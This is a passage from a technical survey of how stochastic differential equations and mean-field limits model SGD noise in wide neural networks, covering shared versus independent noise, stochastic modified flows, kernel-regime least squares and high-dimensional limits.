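Up to a fixed time T, the largest squared distance between m neurons of the finite network and m solutions of the limiting equation is, on average, at most C/N. The proof pairs each neuron with a solution that has the same starting point and the same Brownian motion. The two then differ only because one depends on the N actual neurons and the other on ρₜ. An average over N independent neurons typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√N, and the equations magnify this error by at most a constant factor before time T. The bound for β below 1 has a second term, N^(−(1−β))/B, which is absent here because the limiting equation includes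 the noise.

The assumptions are the same as for β below 1. De Bortoli and colleagues note that sigmoid neurons with fixed output weights and squared loss satisfy the smoothness conditions.

### Experiments with handwritten digits and photographs

De Bortoli and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, using ordinary SGD with batches of 100. Their theorems do not cover ReLU. They plotted histograms of one coordinate of the neurons' weights at increasing widths. The histograms stabilized for β = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the limit at β = 1 looked different from the limit at smaller β. At β = 1 and N = 10,000, lowering γ brought the histogram back to the noiseless one, as the equation predicts.

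A second MNIST experiment tested for randomness directly. All N = 10⁶ neurons started with the same weights, so any difference between runs had to come from the batches. In seven independent runs with β = 0.75, the first weight ended at practically the same value each time, whereas with β = 1 it ended at different values.

With γ = 1 and a training time of 100, the runs take 100 steps at β = 1 and about 3,160 at β = 0.75. According to the formula above, the standard deviation of the noise at β = 0.75 is about 18% of its value at β = 1. So even with a million neurons, this network is not very close to the noiseless limit, although the remaining noise was too small to matter in the plot.

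De Bortoli and colleagues compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a training time of 10,000, using γ = 0.1. They averaged the weights over training, leaving out the first 1,000 steps.

| Width N | Training accuracy, β = 0.75 | Training accuracy, β = 1 | Test accuracy, β = 0.75 | Test accuracy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
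| 50,000 | 100% | 99% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

The networks with β = 1 fitted the training data less closely but did slightly better on new images. De Bortoli and colleagues conclude that the larger learning rate has a regularising effect. The gain is at most one percentage point, and they don't report how much the results varied between runs. At N = 50,000, the learning rate for β = 1 is about 15 times as large, so we cannot separate the effect of the noise from other effects of larger steps in this comparison.

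These experiments all use real SGD, so they do not test the assumption that the neurons' Brownian motions are independent. They do support the prediction that the noise survives at β = 1, because that prediction does not depend on how the noise in different neurons is related.

### Neurons that start out equal

The second MNIST experiment is in fact a good example of what independent noise gets wrong. Suppose all neurons have the same initial weights w and the same fixed output weight a. Each step of SGD then changes every neuron by the same amount,

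ε (y − f(x)) a φ′(w·x) x,

so the neurons are still equal after the step, and they stay equal however long training lasts. The output is always aφ(w·x). A million neurons trained with learning rate η behave exactly like one neuron trained with learning rate ε.

Under the SDE with independent noise, the neurons separate immediately. After a short time t, the variance of the weights within the network is about εΓ(w, w)t/B. The neurons can then specialise, and the network can represent functions that a single neuron cannot represent and that SGD can never reach from this starting point.

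The plot of the seven runs shows only one weight per run. When β = 1, that weight varies between runs under both models, so the plot does not reveal the problem. Plotting two neurons from the same run would distinguish the models, because their values would be identical under SGD but different under independent noise.

The mismatch arises because the derivation of the SDE considers one neuron at a time. The SDE gives each neuron's noise the right covariance, Γ(θᵢ, θᵢ)/B. But SGD also produces a covariance of Γ(θᵢ, θⱼ)/B between neurons i and j, which the SDE sets to zero even though it is generally far from zero. For example, if the activation is increasing and all output weights are equal, a training example pushes every neuron along x when the output is too low and along −x when it is too high.

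The example with equal neurons shows that the result for β = 1 cannot extend to discrete SGD as long as the Brownian motions are independent. This problem does not arise for β below 1, because both kinds of noise vanish in the limit.

### Which noise reaches the output

The network of linear neurons from the previous section shows what happens to the output. Each neuron has one weight θᵢ, the output f is the average of the weights, and the labels have mean 0 and variance 1. One step of SGD adds ε(ȳ − f) to every weight, where ȳ is the mean label of the batch. The two SDEs are

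- with shared noise, dθᵢ = −f dt + √(ε/B) dW;
- with independent noise, dθᵢ = −f dt + √(ε/B) dWᵢ.

Averaging over the neurons leaves the shared noise unchanged, so the long-run variance of f is ε/(2B) at every width. Independent noise partly cancels in the average, which reduces the variance to ε/(2BN). The table shows the standard deviations after 100 steps for N = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, with all weights starting at 1.

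| | Output, between runs | Weights, within one run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (exact) | 0.229 | 0 |
| SDE with shared noise | 0.224 | 0 |
| SDE with independent noise | 0.002 | 1.0 |

With independent noise, the output is almost deterministic, but the weights keep spreading apart because the loss depends only on their average. Training corrects a shared disturbance, which changes the average, but not disturbances that cancel out. Even a single weight has the wrong variance, 1.0 instead of 0.05. Matching each neuron's noise at every step is therefore not enough to predict how one neuron behaves over a longer time.

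The same cancellation occurs in nonlinear networks. De Bortoli and colleagues prove that the distribution of all the neurons in their model converges to the deterministic ρₜ both at β = 1 and below it. Each neuron moves randomly, but the output of the infinitely wide network, an average over ρₜ, is the same in every run.

The choice of noise also affects their explanation of the regularising effect. They show that if Γ(θ, θ) equals σ² times the identity matrix everywhere, with σ² constant, the McKean–Vlasov equation performs gradient descent on the loss plus an entropy term, (γσ²/2B) ∫ρ log ρ. This term penalises distributions that concentrate many neurons in a small region. The linear network meets this condition with σ² = 1, but SGD shifts its distribution of weights along the line without changing the distribution's shape, so the entropy stays constant. Gradient noise may still cause the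 improvement on CIFAR-10, but this argument does not explain it for SGD.

Even with shared noise, an SDE for an infinitely wide network is accurate only if the step size ε is small. At β = 1, ε equals γ at every width, so SGD still moves in discrete steps when N is infinite. In the linear network, the exact long-run variance of the output is ε/(B(2 − ε)). At γ = 1, the value in the MNIST experiments, this is 1/B, twice what the SDE with shared noise predicts.

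### A random distribution of neurons

*Stochastic moments dynamics* (2025) describes a general system of particles with both kinds of noise:

dXᵢ = b dt + s dWᵢ + s⁰ dW⁰,

where the coefficients may depend on Xᵢ and on the distribution of all the particles. Each particle has its own Brownian motion Wᵢ, and all of them share W⁰. Without the shared noise, we expect propagation of chaos. With it, the particles become independent only if we hold the path of W⁰ fixed. The limit is a conditional McKean–Vlasov equation, whose coefficients depend on the distribution of X given W⁰. A different path of W⁰ gives a different distribution.

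The model of De Bortoli and colleagues has only the first kind of noise, and SGD has only the second. But SGD needs more than one shared Brownian motion, because different examples push a neuron in different directions. Suppose the data set consists of K equally likely examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K). We can give each example its own Brownian motion Wₖ and let the noise of a neuron at θ be

√(ε/B) × (1/√K) ∑ₖ ξ(θ; ρ, xₖ, yₖ) dWₖ.

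All neurons share the same K Brownian motions, but the coefficients on those motions depend on each neuron's θ. The covariance between the noise of neurons at θ and θ′ is εΓ(θ, θ′)/B per unit of time, as in SGD. For continuous data, the sum over Brownian motions becomes the integral ∫ξ(θ; ρ, z) W(dz, dt) over examples z = (x, y).

Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022), in *Conservative SPDEs as Fluctuating Mean Field Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this noise in an equation for the whole distribution ρ. Their stochastic mean-field equation is a stochastic partial differential equation (SPDE), which means that its solution is a function of θ that changes randomly over time:

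dρ = −∇·(ρv) dt + (ε/2B) ∇²:(ρΓ) dt − √(ε/B) ∇·(ρ ∫ξ W(dz, dt)).

- **The first term** is the transport equation of the previous section. It carries the neurons along the average velocity v.
- **The second term** contains second derivatives, summed over all pairs of coordinates, with Γ taken at (θ, θ). On its own it would make the distribution spread out, like heat in a metal bar.
- **The third term** moves the neurons in the random direction that the current batches favour. It makes ρ differ from run to run.

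The last two terms both come from noise that all neurons share. Suppose there is no drift and the noise moves every neuron by the same random amount √(ε/B) W(t). The distribution then shifts without changing shape, and its density at θ is ρ₀(θ − √(ε/B) W(t)). Expanding this to second order in the change of W gives the equation's third term, which has a first derivative of ρ and the random change dW, and its second term, which has a second derivative and dt. The second term therefore describes how uncertain the neurons' common position becomes over many runs, not neurons spreading apart within a run. Averaging the equation over runs shows this, because the third term drops out and the spreading remains.

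All three terms only move neurons, so the total probability stays 1. Mathematicians call such an equation conservative.

Earlier work by Rotskoff, Vanden-Eijnden and others had suggested an equation of this kind informally. The difficulty was to show that it has exactly one solution. The obvious version uses a square root of the noise covariance, which may not be smooth. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi avoid the square root by working with ξ directly. They also construct solutions by following individual neurons:

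dθₜ = v(θₜ; ρₜ) dt + √(ε/B) ∫ξ(θₜ; ρₜ, z) W(dz, dt).

For a given realisation of the noise, this defines a map from each starting point to a later position, and applying the map to ρ₀ gives the distribution ρₜ. Neurons with the same starting point stay together, as in SGD. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi also prove that two neurons with different starting points never meet. These results require v and ξ to change at most in proportion to changes in θ and ρ.

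### How fast the limit arrives, and why the order does not matter

When ε is fixed, η grows in proportion to N as N goes to infinity. The distribution of N neurons that follow the SDE with shared noise solves the stochastic mean-field equation exactly. The width enters only through the starting distribution, which consists of N points instead of the smooth ρ₀. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi prove that an initial difference between two distributions grows by at most a constant factor, on average, up to time T. They conclude that the finite network approaches the limit at the rate N^(−1/2), with a constant that does not depend on ε.

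This rate needs a qualification because the difference is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other. Random sampling gives an error of order N^(−1/2) for the average of a fixed smooth function over the initial neurons. For the Wasserstein distance, the general sampling bound is of order N^(−1/4) if each neuron has at most three weights, and N^(−1/d) if it has d ≥ 5 weights. With 784 weights per neuron, as in the MNIST experiments, N^(−1/d) is still 0.98 at a million neurons, because a million points cannot cover a space with that many dimensions. The finite network still converges to the limit, but convergence in this distance can be extremely slow.

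Letting ε go to zero turns the stochastic mean-field equation into the noiseless transport equation, with a squared error of order ε. Together, the two results bound the mean squared distance between the finite network and the transport equation by

C (ε + δ_N),

where δ_N is the mean squared error of sampling the initial neurons. The bound has no term such as εN, which could grow if one limit ran ahead of the other, so both orders lead to the same place:

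- If ε goes to zero first, the batch noise disappears and N neurons follow gradient flow from random starting points. As N grows, the randomness of the starting points disappears too.
- If N goes to infinity first, the starting distribution becomes deterministic but the batch noise remains. It disappears when ε goes to zero.

The limits N → ∞ and ε → 0 can be taken in either order, but both are needed to reach the transport equation. Since ε = γN^(β−1), setting β = 1 keeps ε at γ as N goes to infinity, and the distribution stays random. For every β below 1, ε shrinks to zero as N grows, and the distribution follows the transport equation in the limit.

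So far the comparison has been between two continuous-time models. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi compare their equation with SGD itself at β = 0, with a batch of one, a smooth bounded activation, and bounded data and initial weights. They prove that if the equation starts from the network's own N initial neurons, its error shrinks faster than N^(−1/2). The transport equation from ρ₀ has a larger error, of order N^(−1/2), because it does not reproduce the Gaussian fluctuations of the central limit theorem, as their equation does. They expect their equation's error to be of order 1/N, but proving this would require a rate of convergence in the central limit theorem for SGD, which was an open problem.

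### Stochastic modified flows

The result for β = 0 does not cover SGD with a fixed ε, where the noise survives. Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023) treat that case in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They begin with a weakness that the usual SDE has at any width.

Suppose we train the same network with the same batches from two starting points, θ and θ′, where θ now stands for all the weights. The usual SDE gives the right distribution for each run to the stated order, but it can get the covariance between the runs wrong. After one step of SGD, that covariance is η²E[ξ(θ)ξ(θ′)ᵀ]. If we drive both copies of the SDE with the same Brownian motion, we get about η²Σ(θ)^½Σ(θ′)^½ instead.

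The earlier example with losses ½(H + ξ)θ², where ξ is a standard Gaussian draw, shows the difference. One step multiplies θ by 1 − η(H + ξ), so two runs that start at 1 and −1 with the same ξ remain mirror images of each other, and their covariance after one step is −η². The SDE has the diffusion coefficient √η|θ|, so its noise pushes both runs in the same direction, moving one away from zero and the other towards it. This gives a covariance of about +η².

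A stochastic modified flow keeps the noise of each example separate:

dθ = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²) dt + √η ∫ξ(θ; z) W(dz, dt).

The flow has the same drift as the second-order SDE, and each single run has the same distribution under both. But the flow also gives the right joint distribution for runs from any fixed number of starting points, with an error of order η². In the example, its noise term is √η θ dW, which pushes the two runs in opposite directions and, unlike |θ|, has no kink at zero. The theorem requires the individual losses to have six bounded derivatives, but it doesn't require Σ^½ to be smooth.

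The neurons of a wide network are in the same situation as these runs: the same batches move many points at once. For this case, Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi let v and ξ depend on the distribution ρ. The drift correction then has two parts, one because a neuron's velocity changes as it moves, and one because its velocity changes as the other neurons move. For a smooth function F of the distribution, they bound the difference between the average of F under SGD and under the flow by

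C (ε² + √δ_N),

where C depends on neither ε nor N. Without the drift correction, the first term is of order ε. This is a comparison with discrete SGD that holds at fixed ε and arbitrarily large width.

The second term limits how useful the bound is for real networks. Making this term as small as ε² requires N to be at least of order ε^(−8) for neurons with at most three weights, and ε^(−2d) for neurons with d ≥ 5 weights. For ε = 0.1 and 11 weights, that is 10²² neurons, up to a constant. Far fewer neurons may be enough. In the linear network with random initial weights of variance 1, for example, the finite width changes the average of f² by at most 1/N.

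### Which equation suits which question

The McKean–Vlasov equation of De Bortoli and colleagues gives the correct point at which noise survives, β = 1, and the correct size of one neuron's noise in one step. It is the easiest of the three equations to analyze because ρₜ is deterministic. For example, De Bortoli and colleagues prove that, for neurons with a single weight, the equation has a stationary distribution if the weights have a strongly convex penalty and the noise variance stays above a positive constant. The equation suits algorithms that actually add separate noise to each neuron, such as the version of SGD with added Gaussian noise that Descours, Guillin and colleagues studied. It is unsuitable for studying how much the output of an SGD-trained network varies or how diverse its neurons become.

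Those questions require a model in which all neurons share the same noise. The stochastic mean-field equation is such a model. It describes how the distribution of neurons, and therefore the output and the loss, varies from run to run at a large width and a small fixed ε. Its solution is a random distribution, so each simulation shows only one possible run, and estimating a variance requires many simulations. We can simulate the equation with a finite number of neurons, provided that they all receive the same noise.

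The stochastic modified flow is the better choice when the drift correction matters, or when we compare runs that use the same batches. For instance, we may want to know whether networks with different initial weights eventually converge to the same solution. Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi point out that we cannot answer this with the usual SDE, because the answer depends on the joint distribution of the runs. Their theorem covers a fixed span of training time, so it does not establish the long-run behavior either.

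## The kernel regime: noise in networks that train almost linearly

In the mean-field scaling, batch noise persists at infinite width only if the learning rate η grows in proportion to the width N. In the kernel scaling, which divides the output by √N instead of N, a constant learning rate is enough. Each neuron then barely moves, but the same batch moves all the neurons at once, so their tiny movements add up to a random change in the output.

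### Linear regression with a fixed kernel

With a constant η, one step of SGD moves each neuron by about 1/√N. Expanding the output around the initial weights θ₀ gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linear term sums N products, one per neuron. Each multiplies a gradient by a weight change, both of order 1/√N, so the sum is of order one. For a smooth activation, the quadratic term sums N contributions of order N^(−3/2), so it is only of order 1/√N. A very wide network therefore trains like a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). Under squared loss, this is least-squares regression, usually with far more weights than examples.

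A step on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the output at any input x by −ηK(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) equals

(1/N) ∑ⱼ [φ(wⱼ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² φ′(wⱼ·x) φ′(wⱼ·x′) x·x′].

The kernel is an average over neurons, so it approaches a deterministic value as N grows. It stays at that value during training because the weights barely move.

### A limit that is random only at the start

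Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Neural Networks with the Xavier Initialization*, proved a limit for η = α/N, with a constant α. They train on n fixed examples with a batch of one, and one unit of time stands for N steps. As N goes to infinity, the vector h of outputs on the training inputs follows

dh/dt = (α/n) K(y − h), with h(0) = G.

Here y is the vector of labels, K is now the n × n matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ), and G is a Gaussian vector from the random initial weights. The solution is h(t) = y − e^(−αKt/n)(y − G), which is deterministic given G.

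If K is positive definite, the training loss goes to zero. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that this holds for sigmoid and tanh networks when the inputs point in distinct directions and the initial weights can take any value. Their theorem requires a bounded activation with two continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

The batch noise disappears because η shrinks as the width grows. One step changes the output by an amount of order 1/N, so N steps contribute a total noise variance of order 1/N. The randomness of the initial output is of order one at every width. In the mean-field scaling with a constant learning rate, the two were of the same order.

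### An SDE for the training errors

If η stays constant as N grows, the noise stays too. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved that over any fixed number of steps, the output of an infinitely wide network follows the kernel update above, one example at a time. Their result covers many architectures, including residual networks and transformers. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i. When SGD draws example i, every error changes at once:

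rⱼ ← rⱼ − ηKⱼᵢ rᵢ for j = 1, …, n.

The SDE with the same drift and noise covariance is

drⱼ = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ Kⱼᵢ rᵢ dt + √(η/n) ∑ᵢ Kⱼᵢ rᵢ (dWᵢ − dW̄).

Each example has its own Brownian motion Wᵢ, and W̄ is their average. The equation subtracts W̄ because drawing one example means not drawing the others. For a batch of B examples, η/(nB) replaces η/n under the root.

This is the equation that *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) studies, written for the errors instead of the weights. Its noise coefficients are linear in the errors, so they have no kink, unlike some square roots of the noise covariance.

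For least squares, the SDE matches SGD more closely than usual. Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, proved that the SDE's Euler–Maruyama discretisation with step length η has exactly the same mean and covariance as SGD after every step. Any difference in mean or covariance between the SDE and SGD is therefore discretisation error.

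### Where the noise points and when it stops

SGD can move the weights only along the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) at the n training examples, so its noise lies in the span of these vectors. A network with 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons has 7.85 million weights, but with 1,000 examples the noise spans at most 1,000 dimensions. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien insist that a good SDE must have this property. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the weights would also perform a random walk in the millions of remaining dimensions. This walk would change the network's outputs at new inputs but not at the training examples.

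The noise must also vanish when the network fits every example. It does in the SDE above, because every noise term contains a factor rᵢ. Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, point out that an SDE cannot converge to a minimum unless its noise vanishes there. They also show that if the loss ever reaches zero, the weights never change again.

These two properties determine where training ends. For small enough η, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that the weights converge with probability one to the perfect fit nearest to θ₀. If K is invertible, the output of the trained network at a new input x is

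f(x; θ₀) − ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ rⱼ(0).

The batches do not appear in this formula, so two runs that start from the same weights but use different batches take different paths to the same function. In the kernel regime, batch noise can persist throughout training without affecting the final network, and trained networks differ only because of their initial weights.

An SDE with constant noise does not reproduce this result, because it never stops fluctuating. Ali and colleagues show this for a single weight when all labels are zero. The weight converges to zero under SGD and under the SDE with the correct covariance, but under their constant-noise SDE its variance converges to η/(2B). Fixing the covariance at its value at the minimum does not solve the problem, because that value is zero, which reduces the SDE to gradient flow.

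### One error at a time

Suppose K is k times the identity matrix, so a step on one example leaves the other errors unchanged. With a batch of one, each step picks one error at random and multiplies it by 1 − ηk. The average of r² for any given error then falls by a fraction (2ηk − η²k²)/n per step. Dividing by η gives a decay rate per unit of time of

- (2k − ηk²)/n for SGD;
- (2k − ηk²(1 − 1/n))/n for the SDE.

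With a batch of one, SGD is stable in mean square if ηk is below 2, and the SDE is stable if ηk is below 2n/(n − 1), which is 2.02 for n = 100. The thresholds differ because the SDE omits the square of the average step, which the moment equations of Schmid and Murray include. The gap is small because this square is tiny compared with the noise. Larger batches widen the gap. If SGD draws its batches with replacement and n = 100, the threshold at B = 10 is 18.3 for SGD and 20.2 for the SDE, and at B = 100 it is 100.5 for SGD and 202 for the SDE.

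The difference is much larger in the typical error than in the mean square. The table shows the factor by which an error changes in one epoch of 100 steps, for n = 100 and B = 1. The typical factor is the geometric mean, which determines how almost every run behaves over many epochs.

| ηk | Mean square, SGD | Mean square, SDE | Typical size, SGD | Typical size, SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
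| 1 | 0.366 | 0.364 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 1.9 | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.900 | 0.025 |
| 2.5 | 3.46 | 3.28 | 1.50 | 0.004 |

At ηk = 1, SGD sets an error to exactly zero the first time it draws that example. After one epoch, about 63% of the errors are zero and the rest have not changed. SGD takes 519 steps on average to fit all 100 examples. Under the SDE, each error follows a geometric Brownian motion, the exponential of a Brownian motion with drift, so it never reaches zero. If all errors start at 1, the average of r⁴ after one epoch is 0.37 for SGD and 7.0 for the SDE, although the averages of r and r² agree to within 1%.

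At ηk = 2.5, every draw under SGD makes an error 1.5 times as large, so training diverges. Under the SDE, the error converges to zero in almost every run, but the mean square still grows because a few errors become enormous.

The logarithm of the typical factor is a Lyapunov exponent, an average rate of exponential growth. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that SGD is stable in probability at a point exactly when this exponent is negative. According to *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023), the learning rates that are stable in mean square at a perfect fit form a single interval, whereas those that are stable in probability can form several separate ones. In the example, SGD's limit is ηk = 2 under both criteria. The SDE has nearly the same limit in mean square, but its Lyapunov exponent is negative at every learning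 rate. An SDE that matches the second moments of SGD can therefore still mispredict a typical run.

More data does not fix this. As n grows, the mean squares get even closer, but the number of times SGD draws a given example in an epoch approaches a Poisson variable with mean 1. The error still changes in rare, large jumps, which Brownian motion cannot reproduce. A smaller learning rate helps, as the first row of the table shows, and the weak approximation theorems cover this case.

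The noise term still helps predict the expected loss. Perko's leading-error formulas imply that, in this example, the SDE is more accurate than gradient flow at small η for every batch size below (n − 1)/2, about half the data set.

### How fast the errors shrink

Let M be the largest diagonal entry of K, and μ the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K/n. For η below 1/(3M), Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that under the SDE the expected squared distance to the final weights θ* satisfies

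E|θ(t) − θ*|² ≤ |θ₀ − θ*|² e^(−μ(2 − Mη)t).

In the one-error-at-a-time example, M = k and μ = k/n, so the exponent is −(2k − ηk²)t/n. This matches the decay rate given above for SGD and is only slightly slower than the rate of the SDE itself.

When μ is tiny, as it often is for real kernels, this bound is of little use for the lengths of time people train for. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien add a second bound that falls like t^(−α) for any positive α. The constant in front is large if much of the initial error lies in directions with small eigenvalues. In their simulation of SGD with 100 examples and 200 weights, the error first fell like a power of t and then, after a time of about 1/μ, exponentially.

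Ali and colleagues use the same SDE to compare early stopping with ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. Stopping at time t acts much like a ridge penalty of strength 1/t. In one of their numerical examples, the SDE stopped at the best time had a risk 1.0032 times that of the best ridge estimate.

Recent work derives convergence rates for SGD without using an SDE, and for larger steps. Setting η = 1/Kᵢᵢ makes the error on the current example zero. This is the method that Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for systems of linear equations, which moves to the nearest point that solves one equation and then does the same for the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (2013) identified the randomised version as SGD with weighted sampling. Unless K is diagonal, solving one equation changes the errors on others, so the method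 generally needs infinitely many steps to solve them all.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proves that at η = 1/M the expected loss after t steps falls slightly faster than t^(−3/4), however small the eigenvalues are. The best earlier guarantee was t^(−1/2). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) improves the rate to 1/t for every constant learning rate below 2/M. That range is six times as wide as the SDE theorem's, and it includes the point ηk = 1, where the SDE predicts typical errors incorrectly.

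The one-error-at-a-time example shows that no power of t better than 1/t is possible in general. At ηk = 1, its expected loss after t steps is (k/2n)(1 − 1/n)^t |θ₀ − θ*|², which is about 0.18 k|θ₀ − θ*|²/t for a data set with n = t examples.

SDE methods may have more to offer where the kernel changes during training. Lugosi and Nualart study deep networks without activation functions, whose output is linear in the input but not in the weights. If the first layer starts at zero, the other weights start positive and the output weights are large enough, the SDE converges to a perfect fit with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided η is small. They expect similar behavior in nonlinear networks but could not verify their conditions there.

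### When no perfect fit exists

If the model cannot fit every example, for instance because it has fewer weights than examples, the noise never vanishes. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that for η below 1/(3M) the SDE then settles into a unique stationary distribution, centred on the least-squares solution. Its variance is at most ηMσ²/(μ(1 − ηM)), where σ² is the lowest achievable loss. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) also proves that stationary states exist for an SDE with the true noise covariance.

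Far from the solution, the noise generally grows in proportion to the distance, which gives the stationary distribution heavy tails. In a simplified one-weight version, dX = −X dt + √(η(X² + σ²)) dW, only moments of order below 1 + 2/η are finite. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien regard such tails as consistent with earlier findings about SGD. For the small learning rates in their theorem, however, SGD with a single weight does not have them. Each step replaces θ by

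(1 − ηxᵢ²)θ + ηxᵢ² (yᵢ/xᵢ),

a weighted average of the old weight and the value that fits example i. If SGD starts between the smallest and largest of the values yᵢ/xᵢ, it never leaves that interval, so all its moments are finite. In this case the heavy tails come from the SDE, not from SGD.

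## When the input dimension grows too: equations for a few summary quantities

The weak approximation theorems keep the number of weights fixed while η goes to zero, and the constant C in their error bound Cη depends on that number. If C grows in proportion to the input dimension d, the bound is useless at learning rates of order 1/d. Making η much smaller is rarely practical, because training takes about 1/η steps and, with fresh data, as many examples. Theorists therefore let d grow and η shrink together, and they track a few summary statistics that determine the loss, rather than every weight.

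### One neuron learning one direction

Suppose the input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries and the label is y = w*·x plus noise of variance Δ, where w* is an unknown vector of length 1. A single linear neuron f(x) = w·x learns from one fresh example per step. Its expected loss depends on w only through two numbers, the overlap m = w·w* and the squared length r² of the part of w perpendicular to w*. The expected loss is ½(|v|² + Δ), where v = w − w* and |v|² = (1 − m)² + r².

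One step of SGD adds ηex to w, where e = y − w·x is the error. The squared distance to the target therefore changes from |v|² to

|v|² + 2ηe(v·x) + η²e²|x|².

The middle term has the average −2η|v|², which is the decrease that gradient flow predicts. The last term is the squared length of the step. Each coordinate contributes only about η² to it, but there are d coordinates, so the sum is about η²d(|v|² + Δ). Over the 1/η steps in one unit of time, this adds up to ηd(|v|² + Δ). If η = c/d with a constant c, the contribution doesn't vanish as d grows, and the limit is

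d|v|²/dt = −2|v|² + c(|v|² + Δ).

The extra drift lengthens w in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to w* but does not affect the overlap m, which follows dm/dt = 1 − m. The random part of the change in |v|² has variance of order 1/d per unit of time, so the limit is deterministic even though each step is random.

Under gradient flow, |v|² goes to zero. Under SGD, it levels off at cΔ/(2 − c), or diverges if c exceeds 2. Without label noise, and starting from w = 0, |v|² at t = 1 is 0.135 under gradient flow and 0.368 under SGD with c = 1. This gap stays at 0.23 as d grows, even though η = 1/d goes to zero, so the constant C for gradient flow must grow in proportion to d.

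The first-order SDE is more accurate. Its noise adds η times the trace of Σ to the drift of |v|², by Itô's formula (the chain rule for SDEs), and here that trace is close to d(|v|² + Δ). For d = 1,000 and c = 1, the average of |v|² at t = 1 is 0.3684 for SGD and 0.3682 for the SDE. Theorems that assume a fixed dimension don't guarantee this agreement.

### The general theorem and the critical step size

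Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, turned this kind of calculation into a general theorem for SGD with fresh data. Choose a fixed number of summary statistics u, which are functions of the weights. The theorem requires the following in every bounded region of values of u:

- The second derivatives of each statistic are at most of order η^(−½), and the third derivatives are bounded.
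- The full gradient is bounded, and the gradient noise along the gradient of each statistic is at most of order η^(−½).
- Fluctuations in the second-order effect of the noise, such as e²|x|² above, average out over the run.
- The drift and the noise strength of u approach functions of u alone, and these functions are locally Lipschitz.

If the starting values also converge, u converges to the solution of du = h(u) dt + √S(u) dW. The drift h is the limit of

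−∇L·∇u + (η/2) tr(Σ∇²u),

and S is the limit of the covariance ηJΣJᵀ, where J contains the gradients of the statistics. Ben Arous and colleagues call the second term of the drift the corrector. Itô's formula gives the same drift and noise for the first-order SDE, which explains its accuracy in the one-neuron example. Unlike the fixed-dimension theorems, this one doesn't need a gradient that is Lipschitz everywhere.

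If the conditions hold for one learning rate, they also hold for every smaller one. The corrector and S are both proportional to η, so they can be nonzero in the limit at only one scaling of η, the critical step size, which is of order 1/d in the one-neuron example. At any smaller order they vanish, leaving gradient flow.

The corrector can decide whether learning succeeds at all. In another example of Ben Arous and colleagues, each data point is a d × d matrix λqqᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise, and SGD looks for the unit vector q by fitting the matrix wwᵀ. The statistics are m = w·q and the squared length r² of the rest of w. At η = c/d they follow

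dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²)

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c).

Under gradient flow, where c = 0, r² shrinks to zero and w lines up perfectly with q for any positive signal strength λ, provided m doesn't start at exactly zero. When c is positive, r² settles at c, and m² settles at zero if λ is at most c. If λ is larger than c, m² settles at λ − c, and the squared cosine of the angle between w and q is 1 − c/λ. For λ = 1.2, the squared cosine is 0.92 at c = 0.1 and 0.17 at c = 1.

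### Zooming in on a fixed point

In every example that Ben Arous and colleagues study, S is zero for the natural statistics, so the limit is an ordinary differential equation. This equation does not capture the start of training from a random w, whose overlap with q is of order 1/√d. That overlap is zero in the limit, and if m starts at zero, the equations above keep it there.

To see what happens, we magnify the overlap and follow M = √d m. At c = 1, once r² has settled at 1, M satisfies

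dM = 4(λ − 1)M dt + 2√2 dW.

For λ below 1, this is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a long-run variance of 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.8 and d = 1,500, m therefore keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.06. For λ above 1, M moves away from zero exponentially. At λ = 1.2, M grows like e^(0.8t), so an overlap of 1/√d needs about 4.6d steps to reach order one. Ben Arous and colleagues saw both behaviors in simulations of 10d steps.

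This SDE differs from the usual diffusion approximation near a minimum. It describes a statistic rather than the weights, and it applies near fixed points of the corrected equation, which need not be stationary points of the loss. It can also have no noise in some directions.

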